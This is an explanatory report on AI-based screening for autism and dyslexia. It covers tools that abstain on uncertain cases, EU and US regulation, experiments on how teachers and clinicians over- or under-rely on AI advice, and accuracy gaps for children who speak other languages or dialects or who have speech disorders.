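The device returned no result for 290 children, or 68 percent. When it did return a result, 81 percent of the children with a positive result had autism, and 98 percent of those with a negative result did not. The reported sensitivity of 98.4 percent excludes the 58 children with autism who got no result. Including them, the device identified 63 of 122 children with autism, or 52 percent.

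Megerian and colleagues write that without the indeterminate category, sensitivity would fall to 51.6 percent and specificity to 18.5 percent. These figures count every indeterminate result as a mistake, but even tossing a coin for each of the 290 indeterminate cases would give a sensitivity of about 75 percent and a specificity of about 57 percent. The published comparison therefore exaggerates how much the indeterminate category protects children.

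Clinicians also learned little from an indeterminate result. Of the children who got one, 20 percent had autism, compared with 29 percent of all the children in the trial. The researchers point out that 91 percent of the children with indeterminate results had at least one developmental or behavioral condition, but the rate was the same for the whole trial.

The company has since begun sorting these results into low, moderate and high categories. *Integration of an FDA-Authorized Digital Autism Diagnostic Tool* (Resnik, Lane and Turnacioglu, 2026) reports that, among the 261 children used to develop the categories, 5 percent of those in the low category had autism, compared with 25 percent in the moderate category and 35 percent in the high category. A clinic could use these categories to decide which children should see a specialist first.

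Developers partly choose how often a tool abstains. Cognoa agreed with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that more than 65 percent of positive results and more than 85 percent of negative results had to be correct, then looked for thresholds that met those targets. *Compact subsets of autism screening items predict clinical diagnoses* notes that an adjustment in 2023 produced more definite answers. In later use, 63 percent of 254 children got a definite answer, according to *Digital Mental Health*.

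In the Washington, DC clinic that Resnik and colleagues studied, 22 of 28 children got a definite answer, and 20 of those answers matched the specialist's diagnosis. But 68 percent of the children had autism, so clearer cases may partly explain the higher share of definite answers. Of the six children without a definite answer, two had autism.

A reading screener could abstain too. Suppose a school flags children whose estimated risk of dyslexia is at least 50 percent, clears those below 13 percent and has a person examine the rest. With the accuracy that Thompson and colleagues reported for those thresholds and a base rate of 10 percent, 1,000 children would divide as follows:

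| Result | Children | Have dyslexia |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | 118 | 64 (54%) |
| No clear result | 184 | 26 (14%) |
| All-clear | 698 | 11 (under 2%) |

The middle group is four or five children in a class of 25, which a teacher or reading specialist could manage. The flags and the all-clears are both fairly informative. The design fails if nobody has time for the middle group, because "no clear result" is then treated as an all-clear and 26 children with dyslexia go without help.

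### What clinicians and caregivers want from an autism tool

Researchers at Duke University are developing a different autism tool, which estimates a toddler's likelihood of autism from the medical record without asking the caregiver any questions. Emovon, Driggers-Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding end-user contexts and identifying design preferences*, observed 17 routine checkups at three clinics and interviewed eight clinicians and 20 caregivers. They organized the answers by the five "rights" of decision support, a checklist covering what information a tool provides, to whom, in what format, through what channel and when.

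The last column below translates the idea to reading screening and is not a finding of the study.

| "Right" | Clinicians wanted | Caregivers wanted | Possible version for a reading flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | The data behind the estimate, how the system works, and a next step | The data used, the role of AI, and local services | The tasks that led to the flag, with recordings |
| Person | Results aimed at the clinician | An explanation from the clinician | The class teacher, who then talks to the parents |
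| Format | A score with color-coded graphs, and scripts for talking to families | A short, clear summary | A risk band with its margin of error, and a plain letter home |
| Channel | An alert inside the medical record | A conversation, with a handout | The system the teacher already uses |
| Time | Before the visit, while reading the child's record | During the visit, with time for questions | Before the teacher plans reading groups |

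Clinicians wanted alerts to interrupt them, but only when there was something to do, and they wanted to be able to postpone them. Emovon and colleagues suggest interrupting only for high-confidence predictions and leaving the rest in the record for clinicians to find. A school could do the same by messaging teachers about the strongest flags and listing weaker ones in the class report.

The clinicians prefer to see the estimate before the visit, which conflicts with making their own judgment first. They will already have a number in mind when they watch the child. A system could ask for their own impression before it shows the estimate, but this would add a step to a short appointment.

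Better design also can't fix some of the problems they described. They complained that existing questionnaires overstate children's risk and that families wait a long time because too few people can do evaluations. A clear, well-timed alert would still send those families to the same waiting list.

The interviews show what a small group in one health system wanted, but they do not show which design leads to better decisions. *Designing an AI-based Autism Screening Tool with Users in Mind*, from the Duke Autism Center of Excellence, therefore presents the results as guidance for a tool still in development.

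### Does the EU AI Act cover screening?

The European Union's AI Act places special duties on "high-risk" AI systems, including four kinds used in education. These are systems that decide admissions or assign people to schools, evaluate learning outcomes, assess what level of education a person should receive, or detect cheating in tests.

A reading screener best fits the category of evaluating learning outcomes, which explicitly includes systems whose results steer a person's learning. Schools use screening results to choose extra lessons. The category of assessing the level of education could also apply if the result helps decide whether a child goes to a special class or school. It is less certain that a tool that predicts dyslexia from eye movements alone evaluates learning outcomes, because it may not measure anything the child has learned.

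Most AI-based reading screeners are probably high-risk under the Act, although regulators and courts have yet to settle the question. The Act exempts some tasks that only prepare for a human assessment, but the exemption doesn't cover profiling, which means using personal data automatically to evaluate or predict things about a person, such as health or performance. Estimating a particular child's risk of dyslexia very likely counts as profiling, so a screener probably wouldn't be exempt even if a person made the final assessment.

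The EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. That person should also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically. Schools must give the job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. To have much authority, a teacher would need to be able to correct a score or order a retest.

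Unlike IDEA, the Act would apply as soon as a tool sorts children into reading groups, long before anyone considers a disability. But its duties for the listed uses, including education, do not start until 2 December 2027, because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them.

### When is a screener a medical device?

In the United States, whether the FDA regulates software as a medical device depends mainly on what the company intends it to do. Software for diagnosing a disease or other condition can qualify, and Canvas Dx does because it helps diagnose autism. *Digital Mental Health* reports that the FDA authorized Canvas Dx in 2021 through a route for new types of device and cleared it again in 2025.

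A school screener that predicts weak reading without claiming to diagnose usually counts as an educational test rather than a medical device. Amira Learning, for example, states that its tool does not diagnose dyslexia. Eye-tracking software that helps teachers choose reading groups is probably not a medical device either, but it could become one if the company sold it to clinics for diagnosing dyslexia.

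US law exempts some software that advises health professionals if the professionals can review the basis for its recommendations and don't have to rely mainly on the software. A diagnostic tool would have trouble qualifying if its result came from hundreds of decision trees that no clinician could follow. Software that analyzes signals from a medical sensor can't use this exemption.

The EU's definition of a medical device covers software intended to predict or diagnose a disease, or to diagnose a disability. A company that advertises early detection of dyslexia may therefore find it harder to argue that its product is purely educational. If the device needs an outside safety assessment, its AI is also high-risk under the AI Act, with duties that start on 2 August 2028.

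Before buying a tool, schools should ask the company for its written statement of intended use. If the statement covers only the prediction of weak reading, a school that tells parents the tool detects dyslexia is claiming more than the company has.

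## Do teachers and clinicians rely on flags too much or too little?

Teachers and clinicians do both. Wrong advice from software leads them into mistakes they wouldn't have made alone, and they also reject a good deal of correct advice. Beginners tend to follow a tool too readily, while people with more training are more likely to ignore it when it is right.

No published experiment appears to have given teachers or school psychologists a mix of right and wrong learning-disability flags and recorded how they responded. The closest experiments are on autism referrals, marking, tutoring and medical diagnosis.

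### Measuring reliance

In the clearest design for measuring reliance, a person judges a case, sees the tool's advice and then gives a final answer. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) counts only the cases where the first answer differed from the advice. Over-reliance is how often people switched to the advice when it was wrong, and under-reliance is how often they didn't switch when it was right.

Suppose a teacher judges whether each of 100 children is at risk, and a tool is right about 80 of them. Her answers might look like this:

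| | Children | Teacher right before seeing the advice | Teacher right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tool right** | 80 | 56 | 70 |
| **Tool wrong** | 20 | 14 | 8 |
| **Total** | 100 | 70 | 78 |

With the tool, her accuracy rose from 70 to 78 percent, but her errors on the 20 children it misclassified doubled from 6 to 12. She had first classified 14 of those children correctly and changed 6 of those answers to wrong ones, an over-reliance rate of 43 percent. She also kept 10 of the 24 wrong answers that the tool could have corrected, an under-reliance rate of 42 percent. Her accuracy would have been slightly higher, at 80 percent, if she had followed the tool every time.

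The average doesn't show which children are harmed. If all six new mistakes involve children with dyslexia whom the tool cleared, those children have lost the help their teacher was ready to give them.

Many studies use a simpler measure, the share of wrong advice that matches the person's final answer. In the example that share is 60 percent, although the teacher made half of those mistakes independently of the advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) criticizes such measures for not separating reliance from ordinary agreement.

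In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors who saw a wrong AI suggestion made the same wrong diagnosis in 57 percent of 51 consultations. In another 47 consultations, the software produced a wrong suggestion but didn't display it, and doctors still made the matching mistake 40 percent of the time. Over-reliance could therefore explain only the difference of about 17 percentage points, which was small enough to be due to chance.

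### How accurate are people without a tool?

Teachers are fairly good at ranking their pupils but less good at picking out the ones who need help. *Teacher identification of reading difficulties among Arabic-speaking third graders in Israel* (Khatib-Abbas and Lipka, 2025) cites a review of 16 older studies in which teachers' judgments correlated at 0.66 with pupils' performance. In another study it cites, only half of the teachers identified their poorest reader. In another, teachers thought almost half of their third graders definitely or possibly needed extra reading help, but 25 to 40 percent of those children had normal test scores.

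Khatib-Abbas and Lipka also ran a pilot study with 58 teachers and 112 of their pupils. The teachers identified 80 percent of the children who were weak in both word-reading fluency and comprehension, and 60 percent of the few who were weak only in comprehension. They identified none of the roughly 13 children who were weak only in fluency. They correctly judged 65 percent of the children without difficulties.

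Together, these figures give a sensitivity of about 53 percent and a specificity of 65 percent, well below the 80 percent used for each in the worked example of 1,000 children. The comparison is rough because the tests, ages and languages differ. Still, slow word reading with good comprehension is common in dyslexia, so a tool that measures fluency could give these teachers information they lacked.

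Teachers may know more than they reveal when asked a general question. Cassidy and colleagues report that in earlier research, the teacher questionnaire used in New Orleans, which asks about specific skills, had an AUC of 0.81 in kindergarten, 0.89 in first grade and 0.92 in second grade. The Spanish computer game performed about as well, but it was tested on different children and against a different reference standard.

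The people who carry out full evaluations, which are supposed to settle doubtful cases, often disagree. Kathrin Maki, a school psychology researcher, and her colleagues have repeatedly found low consistency in school psychologists' decisions about learning disabilities. In *School Psychologists' Confidence in Learning Disability Identification Decisions*, a study of 376 school psychologists, Maki, Burns and Sullivan (2018) found that confidence was a poor guide to which decisions were consistent.

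Even moderate disagreement among psychologists matters to a family. If three-quarters of them would reach the same conclusion from a file, two chosen at random would disagree 38 percent of the time. Disagreement also makes reliance harder to measure. When a psychologist overrules a flag, researchers can call this under-reliance only if they have a better way of knowing whether the child has a disability.

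### Teachers and an AI's mistakes

The largest experiment with working teachers concerns marking. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise already marked 5 out of 10, with a list showing which of the five answers were correct. The mark was always wrong, as some teachers saw work that deserved an 8 and others saw work that deserved a 2. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI had.

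When the teachers saw a mark that was too low, their own marks were off by an average of 1.4 points if they thought a colleague had given it and 1.6 points if they thought an AI had. Goulas and colleagues report a 22 percent larger error with the AI label. The raw averages differ by only about 14 percent, so the 22 percent figure presumably adjusts for differences between the teachers. When the mark was too high, the label made no detectable difference.

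A fifth of a point is a small effect. It seems more important that teachers left about half of a three-point error uncorrected, whatever the label, even with the right answer in front of them.

The teachers also rated the AI as less fair and less competent than a colleague, but Megalokonomou observes that this distrust did not make them more vigilant (in Dolan, 2026, *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*). A district therefore can't find out whether its teachers over-rely on a screener by asking whether they trust it.

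An unfairly low mark resembles a false alarm in screening, and an overly generous mark resembles a missed difficulty. If the marking pattern carries over to screening, teachers will let a false alarm stand more often when it comes from software than from a colleague. This is a guess, because marking five answers is much simpler than judging a child's reading.

Chen, Li and colleagues asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether a tutor's praise of a pupil was effective, sometimes with a verdict from GPT-4 (*AI Knows Best?*, 2025). They chose the cases so that GPT-4 was right 80 percent of the time.

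| Participants and advice | Accuracy overall | Mistakes when the AI was wrong | Mistakes when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors, no AI | 69.6% | 51.6% | 25.1% |
| Tutors, AI verdict | 70.3% | 66.0% | 20.6% |
| Tutors, AI verdict with written reasons | 72.6% | 75.0% | 15.6% |
| Others, no AI | 71.4% | 53.6% | 22.3% |
| Others, AI verdict | 74.2% | 75.5% | 13.4% |
| Others, AI verdict with written reasons | 74.8% | 79.7% | 11.5% |

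In the invented example, accuracy rose a little with the AI's help, but mistakes on the cases the AI got wrong rose a lot. Both groups would have done better by accepting every AI verdict. The tutors rejected more wrong verdicts than the other group did, but they also rejected more right ones and were less accurate overall.

The tutors were 22 years old on average, and veteran teachers may behave differently. The researchers also made sure the AI's first five verdicts were right, which probably encouraged people to trust it.

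### Clinicians

The experiment closest to learning-disability screening is about autism. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, 21 pediatric clinicians and trainees each read four real case records and decided whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation. For two of the four, they had help from ADIS, software that underlined behaviors relevant to autism and suggested a diagnosis. Its suggestion was wrong for two of the eight children in the study.

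| | Right decisions when ADIS was right | Right decisions when ADIS was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Still in medical training | 11 of 16 | 0 of 4 |
| Training completed | 9 of 16 | 4 of 6 |

The trainees seem to have followed the software's wrong advice every time, but this was only four decisions. People who were right half the time would get all four wrong about one time in 16. The two children may also have been hard to judge. For one of them, clinicians without ADIS were right in only three of six decisions, and those with it in two of six. Overall accuracy was 57 percent with ADIS and 67 percent without, a difference that could easily be chance. Clinicians were somewhat more confident with the software, even when it was wrong.

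Studies of medical imaging give firmer evidence that experience helps people resist wrong suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong rather than right, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 percent among the most experienced.

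Trust may build up in a similar way in schools. In the worked example, 97 percent of the tool's all-clears are correct, so a teacher who checks a few will nearly always find them right. She then has little reason to keep checking and could miss an all-clear that is wrong.

Following advice can still improve accuracy on balance. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, accuracy in reading X-rays and similar images rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. If the AI were right four times in five, accuracy would rise by about 10 points on average. Students lost 9.6 points when the AI was wrong, twice as much as participants overall.

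Clinicians also reject correct advice. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, examiners disregarded a correct suggestion and made the wrong diagnosis in 16 percent of cases. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study, the participants were mostly nurses. They accepted half of the wrong recommendations and rejected about one in six of the right ones. The same group can rely on a tool too much in some cases and too little in others, and telling the group to trust the tool more, or less, in general would reduce one problem and worsen the other.

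Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own information as independent, although the two overlapped. A teacher makes the same mistake if she counts a flag and her own worry about the same skill as independent evidence.

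### Is a person with a tool better than either alone?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone. According to MIT Sloan, where Malone works, combinations did best on tasks where people outperformed the AI and on tasks that involved creating something.

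This comparison is demanding, so a person working with AI can fail it and still do better than they would alone, as the participants in the praise experiment did. Most of the experiments also used older AI systems, so the result may not apply to current ones.

Later findings are mixed. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people used an AI to check whether court cases met a list of legal requirements. They generally did better than either unassisted people or the AI alone. They caught most of the AI's wrong recommendations, and the right ones helped them more than the wrong ones hurt.

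*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports less encouraging results from a study in which people answered 122 questions on which the AI had little confidence. The AI was wrong on 76 of them. Among people who saw the AI's leading answers, 77 percent adopted its suggestion when it was right, and 61 percent did when it was wrong. Those who rejected a wrong suggestion found the right answer only 29 percent of the time.

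The two tasks probably differ in how easily people can check the advice. A reviewer can look in a court file for a legally required document, but may have no way to check the answer to a hard question. Screening involves both kinds of task, since a teacher can check a recording but not a risk score. The second finding also raises a concern about tools that abstain when unsure, because the person who then assesses those children may find the same cases just as hard.

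### Judging before seeing the flag

The best-supported remedy is to have people record their own judgment before they see a recommendation. Yan (2026) tested this in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* by randomly dividing 240 trainee teachers in China into three groups. The trainees read classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. One group answered before seeing an AI recommendation and could then revise, one saw the recommendation first, and one had no AI. Half of the recommendations were misleading.

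| Final plan and reason both right | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading recommendation | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Good recommendation | 65.2% | 66.2% |

When the AI's advice was misleading, the group that judged first did about as well as the group with no AI, so the extra step removed most of the harm. But in 10 percent of these cases, a trainee still switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

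Judging first would help less with a better tool. If 80 percent of recommendations were good, the same figures would give an accuracy of 62.9 percent for those who judged first and 60.4 percent for the others, a gain of 2.5 points. Even that gain is uncertain. Judging first might make people cling to their own answers, and the margin of error allows for a loss of roughly 12 points when the advice is good, which would outweigh the protection against bad advice.

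Having teachers rate pupils before opening the screening report still seems reasonable, but they should be ready to change their minds after reading it. This matters particularly for slow but accurate readers, whom teachers in the Israeli pilot overlooked.

### Explanations, confidence and base rates

Most of the evidence suggests that knowing the reasons for a flag does not make a teacher better at spotting a wrong one. In the experiment on praise, written reasons increased over-reliance and reduced under-reliance, with no significant effect on accuracy. Tutors spent about 10 seconds on each case when given written reasons, compared with 6 seconds when given the verdict alone. Highlighting the relevant words in the text had no significant effect on reliance.

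*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared several ways of helping people label material. When the AI was wrong, showing people only its judgment did no clear harm, but adding its evidence and reasoning cut their odds of labeling correctly by more than half. For example, someone who would have been right 70 percent of the time alone would be right about 52 percent of the time. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), however, analyses written by a language model did not significantly change accuracy or reliance.

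An explanation can make wrong advice more convincing because the software explains its flags whether or not they are right. If a report states that a flagged boy named colors slowly and misread six nonsense words, both statements may be true even if he was only tired. The report gives his teacher two reasons to accept the flag and none to doubt it, and she may assume from the detail that someone has already considered other causes.

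To detect a mistaken flag, a teacher needs information from outside the software's explanation, such as how the student reads on another day. Recordings of the student's reading are more useful than written reasons because the teacher can compare them with what the software marked. A report could also list what would make the flag doubtful, such as noise or an unfinished task, though researchers would need to test whether this helps.

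Showing the AI's confidence hasn't solved the problem. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, people still did worse than they would have alone when the AI's wrong judgment came with evidence, reasoning and a confidence level. A confidence level helps only if it is low when the tool is wrong, but a tool that misjudges a child's accent may still report high confidence.

A report might also use the base rate to tell the teacher that only about 3 in 10 flagged children have dyslexia. No experiment seems to have tested whether this changes what teachers do. It could reduce over-reliance or lead busy teachers to ignore flags altogether. Schools should still give the figure, because it is accurate and many people would otherwise guess much higher, but pair it with a next step, such as a short follow-up test.

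### Asking for reasons

Some systems require people to justify a decision before submitting it, but the Chinese experiment shows a limit to this approach. Every trainee had to choose a reason as well as a plan, yet those who saw misleading advice before choosing copied both 47 percent of the time. People asked to give a reason may therefore just repeat the tool's. Asking for one piece of evidence that isn't in the screening report, such as a spelling mistake in the child's own writing, is probably more useful.

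The design of the prompt matters too. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), participants looked for errors in AI-written plans and drafts. Those who got prompts about the plan's assumptions were the most accurate, while those who got "what if" prompts were less accurate than those who got no prompt. The advantage of the assumption prompts was not consistent once the researchers accounted for differences between participants and tasks. An added prompt takes up every teacher's time, so a district should test it before making it compulsory.

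### Training

Training might help by making people better at recognizing learning disabilities or by teaching them when to doubt a tool. *Adaptive feedback from artificial neural networks facilitates pre-service teachers' diagnostic reasoning* (Sailer, Bauer and colleagues, 2023) is the main trial of the first kind. It used AI to teach participants rather than advise them about a child, so it didn't measure reliance.

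In the trial, 178 trainee teachers in Germany, working alone or in pairs, assessed six fictional pupils, three with reading or spelling disorders such as dyslexia and three with attention disorders. The trainees read schoolwork, reports and a conversation with the parents, then wrote a diagnosis and their reasons. Half then received an expert's model answer. The others received comments chosen by software, which identified the symptoms and steps of reasoning in their answers and selected from about 40 prepared comments per case. A comment might tell trainees that they had missed a symptom, for example.

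Everyone then diagnosed two more pupils without help. Learning Disability Today's *Artificial intelligence could help teachers identify potential learning difficulties* reports that those who had received the AI's comments scored about 10 percentage points higher for the reasons they gave. They were not generally better at reaching the right diagnosis, so the article's title overstates the results. The number of correct diagnoses differed only for trainees who had worked in pairs with the model answers, who made fewer than every other group.

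Better reasons are still useful because a psychologist who receives a referral needs to know what the teacher saw. But all the pupils in the trial had a disorder, so the trainees could practice telling dyslexia from an attention disorder but not recognizing a child who has neither. Teachers need to recognize such children to catch false alarms.

There is less evidence on the second kind of training. The ADIS researchers recommend teaching clinicians about AI and its mistakes, but they haven't tested whether this reduces over-reliance. Megalokonomou told Dolan that she is developing a course to help teachers recognize when their judgment is likely to be wrong. A course for screening could use recordings and classwork from children whose full evaluations are complete, including some whom the tool wrongly flagged or cleared. Teachers would judge each child, see the tool's result, decide again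 and then learn what the full evaluation found. In ordinary work they wait months for an evaluation result, and they never get one for most children the tool clears.

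## Do flags work equally well for children with other languages and dialects?

Flags probably don't work equally well for these children, but there is too little evidence to say how large the difference is. Few studies have compared flags with children's later reading separately for each group, and fewer still have used full evaluations.

About 21 percent of American school-age children speak a language other than English at home, according to *Predicting Risk for Reading Difficulty among Spanish-English Speaking Students* (Goodrich, Fitton and colleagues, 2026). Schools call those who are still learning English "English learners". Other children grow up with a dialect such as African American English, which has its own regular grammar and pronunciation.

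### Where the errors come from

A flag can be wrong because the software misrecognizes the child's speech, which can happen if she has an accent or a speech disorder. It can also be wrong because the test measures her knowledge of English rather than the skill it is meant to test, or because the publisher set its norms on children unlike her. A human reviewer can catch only some of these errors.

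| Source of error | Example | Can a reviewer catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| The software mishears | A girl reads "cold" correctly but says "col" | Yes, by listening, if the reviewer knows the dialect |
| The test measures English | A boy can't blend the sounds of "chimney" because he has never heard the word | Not by listening, because his answer really was wrong. The reviewer can try words he knows or arrange a test in his first language |
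| The norms come from other children | A girl with one year of English gets a percentile based on native speakers | Not from her report. The district has to ask the publisher which children were in the norm group |
| The child has a speech disorder | A boy reads "rabbit" and says "wabbit" | Often, by comparing his reading with his ordinary speech |

A teacher can tell whether an error comes from pronunciation or reading by having the child say the word without reading it, for example by naming a picture. If a Spanish-speaking girl reads "jam" as "ham" but says "jam" normally at lunch, she is probably giving the j its Spanish sound. This kind of reading mistake is not a sign of dyslexia.

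Amira Learning tells the people who label its training recordings not to mark consistent accent patterns as errors, such as Spanish speakers pronouncing *j* as *h*. This protects children from unfair marks but may hide the fact that a child still needs to learn a letter sound. The company acknowledges that its software doesn't fully discount an accent when it can't distinguish the accent from a reading error.

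### How well does software hear these children?

Speakers of African American English often drop the last consonant of words like "cold", and *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* (2025) links this to recognition errors. That study did not test children reading. KIRA, the Berkeley system, could have the same trouble, because Dong and colleagues gave it only one accepted pronunciation for 165 of its 170 single words.

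*Accuracy of Speech Recognition in Oral Reading Fluency for Diverse Student Groups* (Nese and Kamata, 2020) compared an older speech recognizer with human scorers on 13,180 passage readings by 650 pupils. The table gives the average share of words that the recognizer and the human scorers scored the same way.

| Grade | English learners | Not English learners | Pupils with a disability | No disability |
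|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 89% | 83% | 90% |
| 3 | 90% | 93% | 87% | 93% |
| 4 | 91% | 94% | 90% | 94% |

Nese and Kamata write that agreement was no lower for English learners, but their results show a statistically significant difference in second and third grade. The study included only 46 English learners, so the question is still open. The gap for pupils with disabilities was larger and significant in every grade.

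Neither gap appeared in the scores for words correct per minute. The software counted about four words too few for most groups, and the error was not significantly larger for English learners or pupils with disabilities. Individual scores could be much further off. Among second-grade English learners, the difference between the human and software counts had a standard deviation of almost 13 words.

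Speech recognition errors are only part of the problem. For *An Equitable Framework for Automatically Assessing Children's Oral Narrative Language Abilities*, Johnson, Veeramani and colleagues (2023) recorded 184 children in the Atlanta area retelling a story. A speech recognizer made 26.8 errors per 100 words for speakers of African American English and 25.4 for the others, most of whom also had regional accents. The team then tried two ways of sorting the children into five score bands, using either the recognizer's transcripts or human ones.

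| Scoring method | Transcript | Right band, African American English | Right band, others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | Human | 87.9% | 88.2% |
| Keyword search | Software | 84.4% | 89.7% |
| Trained model | Human | 94.0% | 99.2% |
| Trained model | Software | 94.1% | 99.2% |

With the keyword search, the gap appeared only when software transcribed the speech. The trained model was more accurate for everyone, but it had a five-point gap even with human transcripts, so better speech recognition would not have closed it. The model may have learned to treat some dialect grammar as a mistake. However, the team tested it on only about 74 children at a time, so five points amounts to just two or three of the children who spoke African American English.

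Amira Learning reports more even results. On recordings it kept out of training, its software agreed with expert labels on 95.6 percent of words for African American students, 95.1 for English learners and 95.0 for other American students. The company deliberately drew a large share of its expert-labeled data from the first two groups, which is a sensible way to reduce such gaps.

In the company's Texas study, however, the software and human scorers disagreed on 4.2 percent of words for children whose first language wasn't English, against 2.8 percent for native speakers. That rate is 50 percent higher, though the company considers the difference too small to matter. Some of the difference could arise because children who misread more words give the scorers more to disagree about.

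Software can also rate speakers lower for their accents even when it transcribes their words correctly. Qazinform's *AI models rank English accents differently, raising fairness concerns* describes a University of Washington study of four general-purpose AI models, which rated speakers in job interviews, presentations and English tests. The models transcribed the accented speech accurately but generally gave Chinese and Nigerian speakers the lowest ratings, even for identical content. The study wasn't about children's reading, but it is a reason to be careful with any tool that uses a language model to judge how expressive or fluent a child sounds.

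### Speech disorders

Speech sound disorders affect roughly 3 to 6 percent of Australian preschoolers, according to *Improving Text-Independent Forced Alignment to Support Speech-Language Pathologists with Phonetic Transcription*. Developers train most speech recognizers on typical speech, and *Automated Assessment of Word- and Sentence-Level Speech Intelligibility* notes that recognizers have particular difficulty with disorders that affect control of the speech muscles.

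*An Automated Lexical Stress Classification Tool for Assessing Dysprosody* tested software that detects which syllable a child stresses. The software's results matched experts' judgments more than 80 percent of the time for typically developing children, but less often for children with apraxia, who have trouble planning speech movements.

In the Atlanta study, the speech recognizer made 21.1 errors per 100 words for children with no impairment, 26.8 for those with only a reading disorder and 34.5 for those with both a reading disorder and a language impairment. The last group had only 27 children. If the same thing happens in a reading screener, it will correctly flag some children with dyslexia partly because of recognition errors, and wrongly flag some who read well but speak unclearly. When a school already knows that a child has a speech disorder, it would be safer for someone familiar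 with the child's speech to score the test.

### What differential item functioning can't detect

Publishers usually answer questions about fairness by analyzing differential item functioning (DIF). An item shows DIF if it is harder for one group of children than for another of equal ability. For example, if Black and white children with the same overall score do equally well on most words but Black children do worse on "cold", the word shows DIF, and the publisher can remove it.

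Amira Learning found differential item functioning (DIF) in 5 percent of items or fewer in every comparison it published. The highest rates were between Black and white children, at 6 of 124 items in kindergarten and 5 of 100 in second grade. The published results compare boys with girls, Black with white children, and Hispanic with white children, but not English learners with other children. Another table in the same paper does have a tick for a DIF analysis of English learners. The results for Hispanic children are a poor substitute for that analysis, since many Hispanic children speak English as their first language.

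DIF analysis also can't detect a bias that affects every item equally. In Amira's model, the chance of a right answer depends on ability minus difficulty, θ − *b*. Suppose the software's trouble with a dialect makes every item harder by the same amount, *d*. Then

$$\theta - (b + d) = (\theta - d) - b$$

Children facing harder items would give answers that look the same as those of weaker readers facing ordinary items. The analysis matches children by estimated ability, so it would compare these children with weaker readers and detect no problem with any item.

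The effect on flags could still be large. If a cut score flags 30 percent of a group under fair scoring, lowering everyone's score by half a standard deviation would raise the share flagged to about 49 percent.

The company says that any bias in its speech scoring would show up in the DIF results because it runs the analysis on answers scored by the software. But DIF analysis can detect only bias that affects some items more than others. Speech-recognition errors probably vary from word to word, so the analysis is worth doing, but finding no DIF doesn't rule out bias.

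The company's reliability figures have a similar limit, because reliability measures how consistent a score is. In kindergarten it was 0.91 for both English learners and other children, but software that made the same mistake with a child's accent on every item would also give consistent scores.

### Equal accuracy can give unequal flags

A flag's reliability depends on the base rate, so a tool that is equally accurate for two groups can still produce flags that are more reliable for one group than the other. Suppose 40 percent of a district's English learners and 20 percent of its other pupils will be weak readers of English at the end of the year, and the tool has 80 percent sensitivity and specificity for both groups.

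| For every 100 children | English learners | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Weak readers | 40 | 20 |
| Flagged correctly | 32 | 16 |
| Flagged wrongly | 12 | 16 |
| Share of flags that are right | 73% | 50% |
| Share of all-clears that are wrong | 14% | 6% |

A flag on an English learner is more likely to be right than a flag on another pupil. A teacher who worries about a child the tool has cleared is also more likely to be right if that child is an English learner. To make flags on the other pupils right 73 percent of the time without lowering sensitivity, the district would need a specificity of 92.5 percent for them, and the tool would then no longer be equally accurate for both groups. Unless the base rates are the same or the tool is perfect, a district has to choose between equal accuracy and equally reliable flags.

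The comparison reverses when the flag is used to identify dyslexia. There is no obvious reason for dyslexia to be more common among children learning a second language. If 10 of every 100 children in each group have dyslexia, all ten are weak readers and the tool flags eight of them, then 8 of the 44 flagged English learners have dyslexia (18 percent), compared with 8 of the 32 other flagged children (25 percent). A flag is therefore weaker evidence of a disability for an English learner than for another child, even though it is stronger evidence that she needs help with reading.

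### The New Mexico comparison

New Mexico made Amira compulsory from kindergarten to second grade in the 2025–26 school year (Robbins, 2026, *School Districts Push Back Against State-Required AI Reading Assessments*). Amira replaced a test that children took on a keyboard. In its May 2026 paper, Amira Learning uses the change to test whether listening software is unfair to English learners.

The company reasons that if the software misheard these children, the new test would flag more of them as struggling, and their gap with other pupils would widen. The effect should be clearest in kindergarten and first grade, where spoken tasks count most. Instead, the share of English learners scoring below the 20th percentile at mid-year fell from 54 to 40 percent, while the share of other pupils fell from 29 to 24 percent.

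This is evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, that the new software labels more English learners as struggling. It doesn't show that the flags became more accurate, because the company didn't know which children had reading difficulties. Suppose 40 of 100 English learners needed help. If the old test flagged 54 children, 36 of them correctly, and the new one flagged 40, 28 of them correctly, false alarms would fall from 18 to 12, but the number of children missed would rise from 4 to 12.

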